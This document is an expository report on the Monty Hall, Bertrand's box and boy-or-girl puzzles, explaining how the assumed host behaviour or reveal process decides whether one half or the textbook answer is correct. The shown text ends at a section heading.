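# Coherent Wrong Answers to Monty Hall, Bertrand's Box and the Boy-or-Girl Problem

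## The three puzzles and what makes an answer coherent

Bertrand's box, the boy-or-girl problem and the Monty Hall problem are three puzzles in elementary probability. In each, someone learns one fact about a hidden arrangement of coins, children or doors and has to work out how probable another fact now is. Most people answer one half. The textbook answers are two thirds for the box and the doors, and one third for the children. The arithmetic uses only simple fractions, yet professional mathematicians have got these puzzles wrong in print, largely because it is hard to say exactly what the solver has learned.

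### Boxes, children and doors

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the oldest of the three puzzles in his *Calcul des probabilités* of 1889. *Literal and Liberal Translations of Bertrand's Box Paradox*, by Nick Brown and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers on Bayesian Spectacles, gives the passage in English. Three boxes look the same from outside, and each has two drawers with one coin in each. One box holds two gold coins, another holds two silver coins, and the third holds one of each. Somebody picks a box, opens a drawer and looks at the coin. Bertrand asked for the probability, at that point, that the box is the mixed one. In the version common today, which is closer to that of another French mathematician, Émile Borel, the coin is gold and the question is whether the other drawer also holds gold.

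The argument for 1/2 is that a gold coin rules out the all-silver box, leaving two boxes, only one of which has a second gold coin. The textbook answer is 2/3. Bertrand himself wrote out the argument for 1/2 in order to reject it. He granted that two cases remain but said they are not equally probable.

Martin Gardner, the "Mathematical Games" columnist at *Scientific American*, posed the boy-or-girl problem in 1959, and *Martin Gardner's Mistake* (Khovanova, 2011) reprints his wording. Mr Jones has two children, and the older is a girl. The probability that both are girls is 1/2, which nobody disputes. Mr Smith has two children, at least one of whom is a boy, and the problem is to find the probability that both are boys. Gardner's printed solution listed the families by birth order, struck out girl-girl to leave boy-boy, boy-girl and girl-boy, and gave the answer as 1/3. A reader who treats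 Smith like Jones reasons that one child is a boy and the other is either a boy or a girl, so the answer is 1/2. Five months after posing the puzzle, Gardner accepted in *Probability and Ambiguity* (1959) his readers' objection that the wording leaves the answer open.

That later column also contained a forerunner of the third puzzle. One of three condemned prisoners has been pardoned, and the warden tells one of them the name of another who will die. The game-show version appeared in 1975, when Steve Selvin of the University of California, Berkeley, wrote to *The American Statistician* about Monty Hall, host of the television programme *Let's Make a Deal*. In Selvin's version the contestant chooses among three boxes, one of which contains car keys. Homer (2021), in a short history of the subject, treats the prisoner and game-show puzzles as mathematically the same problem.

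Most people know the Monty Hall problem from Marilyn vos Savant's column in *Parade* magazine of 9 September 1990, where she answered a reader's question. A car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the other two. The contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where everything is, opens door 3 to show a goat and offers to let the contestant switch to door 2. The reader asked whether the contestant should switch, and vos Savant said yes, because door 2 has a 2/3 chance of hiding the car.

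*Behind Monty Hall's Doors* (Tierney, 1991) reports Marilyn vos Savant's estimate that she received 10,000 letters in response, most of them hostile and close to 1,000 of them signed by people with doctorates. *Ask Marilyn* (Lo Bello, 1991) reports that 92 per cent of her mail disagreed with her, as did 65 per cent of the letters from universities. Robert Sachs, a professor of mathematics at George Mason University, argued that showing one door to be a loser changes the probability of each remaining door, "neither of which has any reason to be more likely", to 1/2. He later wrote to her again to admit his mistake.

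Sachs's reasoning follows the same two steps as the argument about the boxes, striking out whatever the information excludes and then sharing the probability equally among whatever is left. The steps are not foolish, and Gardner's printed solution uses them too. Applied to families listed by order of birth, they give the textbook answer of 1/3. Rejecting the steps altogether would therefore mean rejecting one of the three textbook answers along with the popular ones, and it takes a little theory to see when the steps are sound.

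### Models, conditional probability and sure losses

A probability model lists the possible states of the world, exactly one of which is the actual state, and assigns a probability to each. An event is any set of states, such as "the die shows an even number". Probabilities must satisfy three axioms. No event has a negative probability; the event that contains every state has probability 1; and when two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. The axioms do not determine the probabilities of the individual states.

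Conditional probability is the probability of one event on the supposition that another has happened. For an event B whose probability is not zero, the definition is

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B).

This means discarding every state outside B and scaling up the probabilities of the rest until they total 1. With a fair die, the probability of a six is 1/6 and the probability of an even number is 1/2, so the probability of a six given an even number is 1/3. Scaling up preserves proportions, so two equally probable states stay equally probable if both lie wholly inside B. Striking out the excluded states and sharing the probability equally among the rest is therefore a correct calculation of a conditional probability whenever the surviving states were equally probable to begin with and B is the event the solver has actually learned.

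The idea of coherence links these axioms to betting. Frank Ramsey in England and Bruno de Finetti in Italy both treated a person's probability for an event as a price. Someone who gives an event probability 0.3 regards 30 cents as a fair price, whether buying or selling, for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of a person who gives probability 0.51 to both a statement and its denial, and so pays $1.02 for two tickets that together return exactly $1. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. A conditional probability is also a fair price, for a bet that both sides cancel if the condition fails.

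If someone's betting prices violate the probability axioms, some set of bets at those prices is certain to lose them money. According to the reading list *On Dutch Book Arguments*, John Kemeny proved the converse, that no such set exists when the prices obey the axioms. A set of probabilities is coherent if a single probability model contains all of them, so no set of bets at those odds is certain to lose.

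Coherence protects a forecaster from certain loss, but it doesn't make her probabilities accurate. Suppose she gives each face of a die probability 1/6, when the die is loaded to show six half the time and each other face one time in ten. Her probabilities are coherent. They imply a probability of 1/2 for an even number and 1/3 for a six given an even number, but the true values are 7/10 and 5/7. A gambler who knows about the loading can buy tickets from her that pay $1 on a six for about 17 cents, when they are worth 50 cents on average, and he will profit over many throws. But he may lose on any single throw, and no combination of bets at her prices can guarantee him a profit on it.

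A second forecaster has watched the die for a while and gives 0.50 to six and 0.11 to each of the other faces. His numbers are nearly right, and each is closer to the truth than hers, which are coherent but badly wrong. His are incoherent because they add up to 1.05, so he would pay $1.05 for a full set of tickets of which exactly one will pay out a dollar.

### Answers, people and the truth

An answer's coherence is easily confused with its correctness and with the coherence of the person who gives it. Coherence is a property of sets of probabilities, so the number 1/2 can hardly be incoherent on its own. An answer is coherent if a single model can include it along with everything else the puzzle fixes. In Monty Hall, that includes each door's 1/3 chance at the start and the fact that the host has just shown a goat behind door 3.

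A person is coherent only if all of their probabilities fit one model, including their answers to questions nobody has asked, such as what they would have said if the host had opened door 2 instead, or how likely they thought it was, before any door opened, that the host would open door 3. A solver who has never considered these questions may give an answer that fits a good model without holding that model or any other. A correct answer doesn't guarantee coherence either. Someone who gives door 2 the textbook probability of 2/3 but still gives door 1 a probability of 1/2 has assigned a total of 7/6 to two mutually exclusive events.

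An answer is correct if it matches the probabilities of the process that produced the situation, such as the game as the host actually plays it. Those probabilities show up roughly as frequencies when the process runs many times. Tierney tried this at Monty Hall's dining table, with Hall as host. Ten rounds of sticking with the first door won four cars, and ten rounds of switching won eight. Twenty rounds are far too few to estimate a probability precisely, but a longer run of the same game would show the frequency in that game. The forecaster with the loaded die would fail this kind of test, although she could not have found her error by checking her own numbers.

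### The fact and the report of it

Much of the trouble with the puzzles comes from a distinction that ordinary English blurs. "Door 3 has a goat" is a fact about the stage. That the host opened door 3 and showed the goat is an event in the game, and it has a probability of its own. Lo Bello set the two side by side in symbols. Let G be the event that door 3 hides a goat, and let R be the event that the host opens door 3. The car is behind door 1 or door 2 in two of three equally probable cases, so G has probability 2/3, and

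P(car behind door 1 | G) = (1/3) / (2/3) = 1/2.

That is Sachs's number, and the conditioning behind it is valid. In Lo Bello's model of the game, R has probability only 1/2, and given R the car is behind door 2 with probability 2/3. G is more probable than R by 1/6, which is the probability that the car is behind door 1 and the host opens door 2. In that case door 3 also has a goat, but the contestant never sees it. Sachs and the others who wrote to vos Savant had conditioned on the goat being behind door 3, whereas she had conditioned on the host showing it.

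In this report, a *report* is what the solver is shown or told, such as "door 3 has a goat", "this coin is gold" or "at least one is a boy". The *reveal process*, which many writers call the protocol, is the rule that sets the probability of each report in each possible state of the world. A complete model of one of these puzzles needs both the probabilities of the states and the reveal process. Maya Bar-Hillel and Ruma Falk argued in *Some teasers concerning conditional probabilities* (1982) that models in general should represent both the outcome and the experiment that yielded it.

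The distinction between a fact and a report of it sometimes makes no difference. Suppose the contestant picks door 1 and asks the host whether door 3 hides a goat, and the host has to answer truthfully. He will say yes exactly when door 3 hides a goat, so the report and the fact coincide, and 1/2 is the right answer.

In Bertrand's puzzle, the fact that a box contains gold differs from the report that an open drawer shows it. Two of the boxes contain gold, but the mixed box shows it only if the drawer with the gold coin is opened. In Mr Smith's case, "at least one is a boy" is true of three of the four equally probable families, and Gardner's 1/3 follows from that fact alone. The puzzle leaves out who passed the information along and what they would have said about a family with one boy and one girl. The textbook answers of 2/3 for the gold coin and 2/3 for switching in Monty Hall therefore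 depend on the report, while the 1/3 for two boys comes from the fact.

The *Parade* question has a gap of the same kind. *Monty Hall Dilemma Revisited* points out that the story describes a single instance of the host's behaviour, which is compatible with many protocols. Selvin had met this difficulty fifteen years before vos Savant. After several correspondents told him that his solution was wrong, he replied in *On the Monty Hall Problem* (1975) that it assumed Hall knows where the keys are and picks at random when he can open either of two boxes without exposing them. Both assumptions concern the reveal process, and a reader of *Parade* could have made different ones without contradicting the question.

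Such a reader would have a complete model, with a probability for every state and every report. If those probabilities obeyed the axioms, no bettor could use them to guarantee the reader a loss. Under some rules for the host, the model's answer is one half. If that answer breaks no rule of probability, what shows that it is wrong?

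## Hosts for whom one half is the correct Monty Hall answer

Suppose the contestant has chosen door 1 and the host has opened door 3, revealing a goat. Whether one half is the correct probability that the car is behind door 2 depends on the host's habits, particularly what he would have done if the car had been somewhere else.

### From the host's habits to a probability

Let q be the probability that the host shows a goat behind door 3 if the car is behind door 1, and let r be the probability of the same event if the car is behind door 2. If the car is behind door 3, the host cannot show a goat there.

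Each door starts with a 1/3 chance of hiding the car. The probability that the car is behind door 1 and the host shows a goat behind door 3 is therefore q/3, and the probability that the car is behind door 2 and he shows that goat is r/3. The report can come about in no other way, so its probability is (q + r)/3. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(car behind door 2 | goat shown behind door 3) = (r/3) / (q/3 + r/3) = r / (r + q).

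This is a case of Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of a report in each state into the probability of each state given the report. Rosenthal (2008) states the idea as a "proportionality principle" in *Monty Hall, Monty Fall, Monty Crawl*. When several alternatives start out equally probable, their probabilities after an observation are proportional to how probable each of them made that observation.

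The formula gives 1/2 exactly when q and r are equal and not zero. Only their ratio matters, so a host could show a goat behind door 3 in one game out of a hundred and the two closed doors would still be equally likely to hide the car, provided he did so as often when the car was behind door 1 as when it was behind door 2. Anyone who answers one half and accepts that the doors started with equal chances has to assume this kind of host.

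### Three hosts in one table

The standard host always opens an unchosen door with a goat, and picks at random if there are two. If the car is behind door 2, he must open door 3, so r = 1. If the car is behind door 1, he opens door 3 half the time, so q = 1/2, and the formula gives 2/3.

The random host opens one of the two unchosen doors at random, whatever is behind it, so q and r are both 1/2 and the answer is 1/2. The door-3 host always shows a goat and opens door 3 whenever it hides one, so q and r are both 1 and the answer is again 1/2.

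A complete model also has to cover the games that went differently. If the contestant has picked door 1, each combination of car position and report has the following probability.

| Car behind | Host shows | Standard host | Random host | Door-3 host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | Goat behind door 2 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Door 1 | Goat behind door 3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Door 2 | Goat behind door 3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
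| Door 2 | Car behind door 2 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Door 3 | Goat behind door 2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Door 3 | Car behind door 3 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Total | | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The entries in each column are non-negative and add up to 1, so all three models satisfy the probability axioms. Each column also gives every car position a total of 1/3, as the puzzle requires. Within a column, dividing each of the two entries for a goat revealed behind door 3 by their sum gives the probabilities of the two remaining car positions after the host reveals that goat.

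Di Lavore, Jacobs and Román (2024), in *A Simple Formal Language for Probabilistic Decision Problems*, list the standard host's four possible outcomes and condition on the report in the same way. Striking out the outcomes that don't match the report is valid here because each outcome pairs a car position with a report. With a standard host, the popular argument goes wrong at the next step, when it treats the two remaining outcomes as equally likely even though their probabilities are 1/6 and 1/3.

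In Rosenthal's "Monty Fall" problem, the host slips on a banana peel and accidentally pushes open another door, which happens not to hide the car. Rosenthal gives the observation a probability of 1 whether the car is behind door 1 or door 2, whereas the table implies 1/2 in each case. He assumes that the host falls against door 3 and considers only whether a goat is there. Allowing for a fall against the other door would halve both probabilities without changing their ratio.

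Di Lavore and colleagues model the accident by conditioning on the car not being behind the opened door, which is the calculation behind Sachs's answer of 1/2. When the host's choice of door does not depend on where the car is, conditioning on the fact that door 3 hides a goat gives the same probabilities as conditioning on the report of it, so Sachs would have been right about such a game.

When a host who opens one of the other two doors at random reveals a goat, the chance that the car is behind the contestant's door rises from 1/3 to 1/2, even though the host could never have opened that door. The philosophers Fallis and Lewis point out in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* that the host might have exposed the car, which would have lowered that chance to zero. Since revealing the car would lower the chance, revealing a goat has to raise it.

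Pynes argues in *If Monty Hall Falls or Crawls* that Rosenthal has misidentified the crucial assumption and that his Monty Fall example is logically equivalent to the original problem. The two would be equivalent if the host's falls never exposed the car. But if he could just as easily have fallen against the door with the car, q and r are equal and the answer is 1/2.

In Fallis and Lewis's version, the door-3 host is lazy and the latch on door 2 is stiff, so he opens door 2 only when the car is behind door 3. If he opens door 3, the car is equally likely to be behind door 1 or door 2. In Rosenthal's "Monty Crawl", a tired host instead opens the lowest-numbered door he can. If he opens door 2, the car is equally likely to be behind door 1 or door 3, but if he opens door 3, it must be behind door 2.

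Two different complete models therefore give one half for the report in the *Parade* story, so that answer alone doesn't show which host, if either, a person has in mind. The random host shows a goat behind door 3 in a third of his games, compared with two thirds for the door-3 host. The random host also exposes the car in a third of his games, which the door-3 host never does. After a goat is shown behind door 2, the contestant still has even chances with the random host, but is certain to win the car by switching with the door-3 host.

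With other hosts, the answer is below one half. One such host opens a door and offers a switch only to contestants who have already picked the car. Fallis and Lewis note that Jason Rosenhouse, who wrote a 2009 book on the problem, calls a host like this "Malevolent Monty". For this host r = 0, so the formula gives 0, and everyone who accepts the offer loses. The model of this host is as complete as the others once it includes the two thirds of games in which he makes no offer. A host who made the offer only to contestants who had picked a goat would give an answer of 1.

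### Winning overall and winning after door 3

A contestant who always switches wins two thirds of her games against any host who has to show a goat and offer the switch. She loses if her first door had the car, which happens a third of the time. Otherwise the host has to open the only other door with a goat, and the door he leaves closed has the car. Any preference he has between doors doesn't change that total, only how her wins and losses divide between games where he opens door 2 and games where he opens door 3.

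A host who must show a goat has to open door 3 when the car is behind door 2, so r is 1 and switching after door 3 wins with probability 1/(1 + q). *Monty Hall Problem Revisited Once More*, by Coutinho, Massad and Oliveira, describes the chances of a contestant named Portia across this range. In this report's notation, when q = 0 the host opens door 3 only if he has no choice, so Portia is certain to win by switching to door 2. When q = 1, switching wins with probability 1/2. If the host instead opens door 2 and shows a goat, switching wins with probability 1/(2 − q), which Rosenthal sets as an exercise.

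The host opens door 3 with probability (1 + q)/3 and door 2 with probability (2 − q)/3. The overall chance of winning by switching is therefore

(1 + q)/3 × 1/(1 + q) + (2 − q)/3 × 1/(2 − q) = 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3,

and q has dropped out. Over 300 games, the door-3 host would open door 3 about 200 times, and switching would win about 100 of those games. He would open door 2 in the other 100 or so, and switching would win all of them. The total of about 200 wins is the same as for the standard host, although the chance of winning after door 3 is 1/2 with one host and 2/3 with the other.

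Experiments with the game can easily miss this difference. Rosenthal recalls that vos Savant asked mathematics classes across the country to try the game with pennies and paper cups, and they reported that she was right. But switching will win about two thirds of all games even if the pupil playing host always lifts the same cup when he has a choice. Fallis and Lewis suggest counting only the games in which the contestant picks one particular door and the host then opens another particular door. The alternative is to confirm beforehand that the two unchosen doors are interchangeable.

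*Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely (Functional Pearl)* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) presents a programming language that can leave a probability entirely unspecified and compute the lowest and highest values an answer could take. Its Monty Hall program leaves the host's preference between two goats unspecified, and the lowest and highest chances of winning by switching are both exactly 2/3. The program does not condition on which door the host opened; conditioning on door 3 would have given a range from 1/2 to 1.

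The two-thirds guarantee does not extend to the random host. He exposes the car in a third of his games, a contestant who always switches to the remaining closed door wins in another third, and one who always sticks wins in the last third.

### Which question the puzzle asks

People who all thought the contestant should switch quarreled over whether to calculate the overall chance of winning or the chance after the host opens door 3. Morgan and colleagues (1991), in *Let's Make a Deal*, rebuked vos Savant for not using conditional probability, given the doors the contestant chose and the host opened. Gill (2010), in *The Monty Hall Problem is not a Probability Puzzle*, reports that they assumed only that the car was equally likely to be behind each door. With no assumption about the host's preference, the conditional probability that switching wins can lie anywhere from 1/2 to 1, so switching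 never hurts. Gill credits Morgan's group with noticing how few assumptions this conclusion requires.

Vos Savant replied in the same journal. According to Fallis and Lewis, she wrote that "nearly all of my critics understood the intended scenario" and that few of them had raised questions of ambiguity. That is a fair defence against most of her mail, but it does not answer the complaint by Morgan's group. Even if everyone understands the game, the argument that the first door is wrong two times in three shows only that switching wins two thirds of games overall. To show that switching wins with probability 2/3 after the host opens door 3, she needs a further premise about how the host chooses between two goats.

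The mathematician Leonard Gillman raised a similar objection in 1991 and 1992 by describing two games. In the first, the contestant decides whether to switch after the host has opened a door, and in the second, the contestant has to decide beforehand. Gillman thought vos Savant had solved the second game. Coutinho and colleagues find this unfair to vos Savant and believe she meant the first game with an unbiased host, for which the answer is also 2/3.

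Morgan's group also made a mistake, which by Gill's account went unnoticed for almost twenty years until two Wikipedia editors found it. The mistake concerned a contestant who knows nothing about the host's preference and considers a bias towards either door equally likely. For her, a host with two goats to choose from is as likely to open door 3 as door 2, so her answer should be 2/3. Morgan and colleagues acknowledged the error in 2010.

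Gill thinks the whole argument is about the wrong question. In a companion article, *The Three Doors Problem* (2010), he points out that the question in *Parade* was whether the contestant should switch, and that mathematicians replaced it with either the overall probability that switching wins or the probability given everything that has happened so far. He answers the *Parade* question with game theory, treating the host as an opponent who wants to keep the car.

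A contestant who picks her first door at random and then switches has a 2/3 chance of winning, however the host's team placed the car and whichever goats he prefers to show. The host can keep any contestant from doing better than 2/3 by hiding the car at random and choosing at random between two goats, so neither side can guarantee itself a better result. Gill's solution needs no estimate of q. The car doesn't have to be equally likely to be behind each door either, because the contestant picks her first door at random. The solution assumes that the host always shows a goat and always offers the switch.

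Always switching is hard to improve on as advice, but it does not give the contestant a probability for her situation once door 3 is open. Gill sees little point in worrying about that probability, because the contestant doesn't know the host's strategy and so cannot know it. But someone who says "one half" is usually making a claim about that probability, and the success of always switching does not refute the claim. Against the door-3 host, the car is behind door 2 with probability 1/2, and still no policy beats always switching.

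### What the *Parade* wording settles

The wording in *Parade*, "Behind one door is a car; behind the others, goats," gives the number of prizes but not the probability that each door has the car. Most solvers assume a third each. If the car had probability 1/2 of being behind door 1 and 1/4 of being behind each of the others, the answer would be one half even with a standard host.

Gill notices that the door numbers in the problem are ambiguous. In "You pick a door, say No. 1", the number could be painted on the door, or it could be a name given afterwards to whichever door the contestant picked. The same ambiguity applies to the door the host opens, "say No. 3". Vos Savant later wrote that she had meant the numbers as names, but Gill does not find her solutions consistent with any single reading.

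If "door 3" only means "the door the host opened", the contestant has learned nothing about which of the two doors he favours. Her answer for any host who always shows a goat is then the overall probability of winning by switching, 2/3. The answer of one half for the door-3 host is correct only if the numbers are actually on the doors.

The puzzle says that the host "knows what's behind the doors", but a host who opens a door at random could know that too and ignore it. Fallis and Lewis think it reasonable to assume that he uses his knowledge, since the puzzle mentions it. Vos Savant's solution was more explicit. *Marilyn is tricked by a game show host*, a critical commentary on her column, reproduces her version with a million doors, in which the host "will always avoid the one with the prize". That rules out a random host, but it comes from her answer, so someone reading only the question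 would not have seen it.

In the *Parade* game, the host opened another door and showed a goat. The wording leaves open whether he had to open a door, whether he might have exposed the car, and how he would choose between two goats. *The Monty Hall Dilemma Revisited* lists the assumptions behind the answer of 2/3, including that the host acts the same way whether or not the contestant's first choice was correct, and notes that the usual statement of the problem specifies none of them.

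The host's question, "Do you want to pick door No. 2?", shows that this contestant received an offer to switch. *Marilyn is tricked by a game show host* asks what justified vos Savant's assumption that every contestant receives one. If the host makes the offer only to contestants who have already picked the car, anyone who follows her advice to switch will lose.

The column ends by asking whether it is to the contestant's "advantage to switch". Gill stresses that this asks for an action, not a probability. A solver who answers that switching makes no difference implies that it wins with probability one half, but one who answers yes might have almost any probability above one half in mind.

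Fallis and Lewis do not think the gaps are a serious problem. They read the puzzle using two conventions: whatever happens in the story happens every time the game is played, and possibilities are equally likely unless the puzzle gives a reason to think otherwise. Together these give the standard host and the answer of 2/3. Gill distrusts this way of filling gaps because he thinks solvers add whatever assumptions their favourite technique requires. He blames the habit of assuming convenient probability distributions for real disasters, including the wrongful conviction of the Dutch nurse Lucia de Berk.

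The conventions are sensible for a magazine puzzle, and 2/3 is the best answer to the question as most readers understood it. But they are conventions about reading puzzles and do not follow from the axioms of probability.

### Arguments that reach two thirds without the host

Many people who answer 2/3 have paid no more attention to how the host chooses a door than those who answer one half. Fallis and Lewis collected faulty arguments for switching from more than two dozen books, articles and educational videos, some by well-known mathematicians and philosophers. One common argument is that the contestant has a 1/3 chance of having picked the car, so the other two doors together have a 2/3 chance. Because the host was not allowed to open her door, she supposedly learns nothing about it when he opens another. On this argument, her door still has a 1/3 chance, and the other closed door now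 has the full 2/3.

All of those premises are true of the random host, for whom the conclusion is false. The same reasoning fails in ordinary life. Fallis and Lewis imagine someone whose keys are in his pockets, his backpack or his car, and who is too tired to search the car. If he finds nothing in his pockets, the car and the backpack both become more likely locations for the keys, even though he could not have searched the car.

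A stronger version adds that the contestant knew in advance that the host would show her a goat. Martin Gardner and several later writers argued this way. The random host is no longer a counterexample, because his contestant did not know this. But the door-3 host's contestant did know, and the chance that the car is behind her door still rises from 1/3 to 1/2 when he opens door 3. Rosenthal called an argument of this type a "shaky solution" in 2008, although Fallis and Lewis found him relying on it without reservation a year later.

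Another familiar argument is that switching wins whenever sticking would have lost, which is two times in three. It doesn't apply to the random host, because both choices lose when he exposes the car. It is sound for a contestant who must decide before the host opens a door, as Fallis and Lewis say Morgan's group had recognised. For a contestant who decides afterwards, it still gives 2/3 for the door-3 host, but the right answer is 1/2.

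Fallis and Lewis also test these arguments on a game in which the car has probabilities of 1/3, 2/15 and 8/15 of being behind doors 1, 2 and 3. The host is otherwise standard and the contestant picks door 1. Her initial chance of having the car is still 1/3, and always switching from that door wins two thirds of the time. Yet when the host opens door 3, the remaining possibilities have probabilities of 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/30 for door 1 and 2/15 × 1 = 4/30 for door 2. Door 2 therefore has a chance of only 4/9, and she should stay with door 1. The chance of door 1 has risen from 1/3 to 5/9, although Rosenhouse had claimed to prove that the host's action leaves the chance of the first door unchanged even when the starting chances are unequal.

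Fallis and Lewis would rather teach people to ask how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis, which in this puzzle means comparing q with r. But they allow one repair to the argument that switching wins whenever sticking loses. If the two unchosen doors are interchangeable before the host acts, the contestant must have the same chance of winning by switching whether the host reveals a goat behind door 2 or door 3. Those two chances average 2/3, so each is 2/3. Fallis and Lewis know of nobody else who has explicitly made this argument, but Gill gave much the same proof in 2010 and credited it to the mathematician Boris Tsirelson. The argument does not cover the door-3 host, who treats the two doors differently, or the random host, against whom always switching wins only a third of the games.

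## How two reveal processes give opposite results for Bertrand's box and the two children

In Monty Hall, the answer depends on how often the host would have shown the same goat if the car had been behind the other closed door. In Bertrand's box, it depends on how often someone would report gold from a mixed box, and in the two-children problem, on how often someone would report a boy when Mr Smith has one boy and one girl. Bertrand's box and the two-children problem start from different odds, so a reveal process that makes 1/2 the correct answer for the coins makes it wrong for the children.

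### One formula for coins and children

Call a pair matching if both items are of the reported kind, such as two gold coins after a report of gold, and mixed if only one is. Let m be the probability of the matching pair before any report, and let k be the odds of a mixed pair against it, so that a mixed pair has probability km. If the pair matches, the report is certain. If the pair is mixed, the report has probability a. A pair with no gold coin, or no boy, cannot give rise to the report at all. The total probability of the report is therefore m + kma, and

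P(matching pair | report) = m / (m + kma) = 1 / (1 + ka).

Bertrand's three boxes are equally probable, so k = 1. For the children, the usual assumptions are that boys and girls are equally common and that the sexes of the two children are independent. The probability of two boys is then 1/4, and the probability of one of each is 1/2, because the boy may be the older or the younger. So k = 2.

The value of a depends on the reveal process. In the *random-item process*, someone picks one of the two coins or children at random and reports its kind. With a mixed pair, they report gold or a boy half the time, so a = 1/2. In the *report-if-true process*, someone looks at both and reports "at least one is gold", or "at least one is a boy", whenever that is true, so a = 1.

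The table gives the probability of each combination of pair and report. The "other" report is "silver" or "a girl" under the random-item process, and "no gold" or "no boys" under the report-if-true process.

| Pair | Report | Box, random-item | Box, report-if-true | Children, random-item | Children, report-if-true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two gold coins or two boys | Gold or a boy | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
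| Mixed | Gold or a boy | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Mixed | Other | 1/6 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Two silver coins or two girls | Other | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Total | | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Matching pair, given gold or a boy** | | **2/3** | **1/2** | **1/2** | **1/3** |

All four columns are complete models that satisfy the axioms. The answer is one half in the two columns where ka = 1. For the coins, that requires a = 1. For the children, mixed pairs are initially twice as common as pairs of boys, so the odds become even only if half of the mixed families would have led to a report of a girl or to no report.

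Anyone who answers one half to both puzzles must therefore assume a different process for each. The textbook answers also require different processes, since 2/3 for the coins comes from the random-item process and 1/3 for the children comes from the report-if-true process. Whether that difference is justified depends on the information each puzzle gives about how the report was produced.

The formula also works for other pairs. *Dice, Mr. Smith, and Monty*, a Skeptic magazine article on ambiguous puzzles, includes a problem about the probability of a double six when at least one of two dice shows a six. Exactly one six (probability 10/36) is 10 times as likely as a double six (1/36), so k = 10. If one die has fallen under the table and the visible one shows a six, a = 1/2 and the answer is 1/6. If a machine dings whenever there is at least one six, a = 1 and the answer is 1/11.

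### The opened drawer

In Bertrand's story, someone reveals a coin by opening a drawer. A person who cannot see inside the mixed box cannot favour the drawer with the gold coin, so a = 1/2 and the other coin is gold with probability 2/3. The answer 1/2 would be right only if the person knew where the gold coin was and opened that drawer every time the box was mixed. Nothing in the story suggests this, so a solver who assumed it would have a coherent model of a different game.

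Falk's *Conditional Probabilities* (1986) gives the same problem with three cards in a hat. One is blue on both sides, one is green on both sides, and the third has a side of each colour. Someone draws a card without looking and lays it on the table, and the upper face is blue. Most people say the hidden face is blue with probability 1/2, by the same argument as for the boxes.

Falk agrees that the blue face rules out the double-green card, but she conditions on the draw itself rather than on that inference. Each of the six faces was equally likely to come out on top. Three faces are blue, and two of those have blue on the back, so the probability that the hidden side is also blue is 2/3.

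She also describes a problem she met in real life. A woman is expecting twins, and before any test, two boys, two girls and one of each are equally probable. (Identical twins always have the same sex, which makes matching pairs more common among twins than among other siblings.) A laboratory tests cells from a randomly chosen amnion, the sac around a fetus, and finds a boy. Here a = 1/2. The puzzles about children differ from those about coins only in k, and for these twins k = 1, as it does for the coins, so the probability of two boys is also 2/3. If the laboratory had instead tested the mother, with a test that was positive whenever at least one twin was a boy, a would have been 1 and the answer 1/2.

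### What Gardner's sentence leaves out

Unlike Bertrand's box, where someone opens a drawer, the boy-or-girl problem doesn't say how the information was obtained. Gardner conceded this in October 1959 and described two procedures that can lead to the same wording. In the first, someone chooses a family at random from all two-child families with at least one boy, and the answer is 1/3. In the second, someone chooses at random from all two-child families, and an informant then says "At least one is a boy" if both are boys and "At least one is a girl" if both are girls. If there is one of each, the informant picks a child at random and names that child's sex. The informant makes a statement about every family, and the children have the same sex in half of all families, so the answer is 1/2.

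Gardner added that the problem had appeared "in unanswerable form" in one of the best recent college textbooks. This mistake is easy to make even while trying to avoid it. Scientific American's *Melt Your Mind with These Probabilities*, a reprint of a version of the 1959 puzzle, supports the answer of 1/3 with a bet on coins. Someone flips two coins and announces that at least one came up heads, "picking this coin at random". According to the article, the reader can then bet that the other is tails and win two times in three. Taken literally, this is the random-item process, and the bet would win only half the time. The reader would win two times in three if the person announced heads whenever at least one coin showed it.

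Many other procedures are possible. Khovanova imagines a Mr Smith who likes to brag about his sons. If he had two, he would say so, so he says "at least one" only when he has exactly one, and the probability of two boys is 0. Another father prefers to play down his sons. If he had a boy and a girl, he would mention the girl, so when he says he has at least one boy, he must have two, and the probability is 1.

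The formula needs a small extension to cover the bragging father, because he would not make the report about a matching pair. Suppose the report has probability b when the pair matches and c when it is mixed. Bayes' rule then gives b/(b + kc), which is the earlier formula with a now standing for the ratio c/b. For two children, the answer is 1/3 when b and c are equal, and it falls below 1/3 only if a father of two boys is less likely to make the report than a father of one boy.

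*Some teasers concerning conditional probabilities*, a 1982 paper by Bar-Hillel and Falk, describes Mr Smith, a father of two, who is out walking with a young boy he introduces as his son. If he chose at random which child to take, his other child is a boy with probability 1/2. Bar-Hillel and Falk also imagine a culture in which fathers always take a son on a walk if they have one. There the boy's presence shows only that the children are not both girls, so the other child is a boy with probability 1/3.

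By their rule that a model should represent the experiment as well as its outcome, a list of four families is too coarse because it omits the father's choice of companion. Combining each family with the choice of the older or the younger child gives eight cases, which are equally probable if the father chooses at random. The companion is a boy in four of them: the older or the younger of two brothers, an older boy with a younger sister, and a younger boy with an older sister. The child at home is also a boy in two of these four. In the culture that favours sons, the eight cases are not equally probable, because a father with a boy and a girl never leaves the boy at home.

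*Variations on the two-child problem* (Börgers and Nour Eddine, 2023) describes an ordinary situation in which the answer is 1/3. At a parents' meeting, the school principal asks families with boys to go to another room to hear about athletics, and Mr Smith gets up. The principal has in effect asked every family whether it has a boy, so a father with one son is as sure to get up as a father with two.

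### Whether one third is the natural reading

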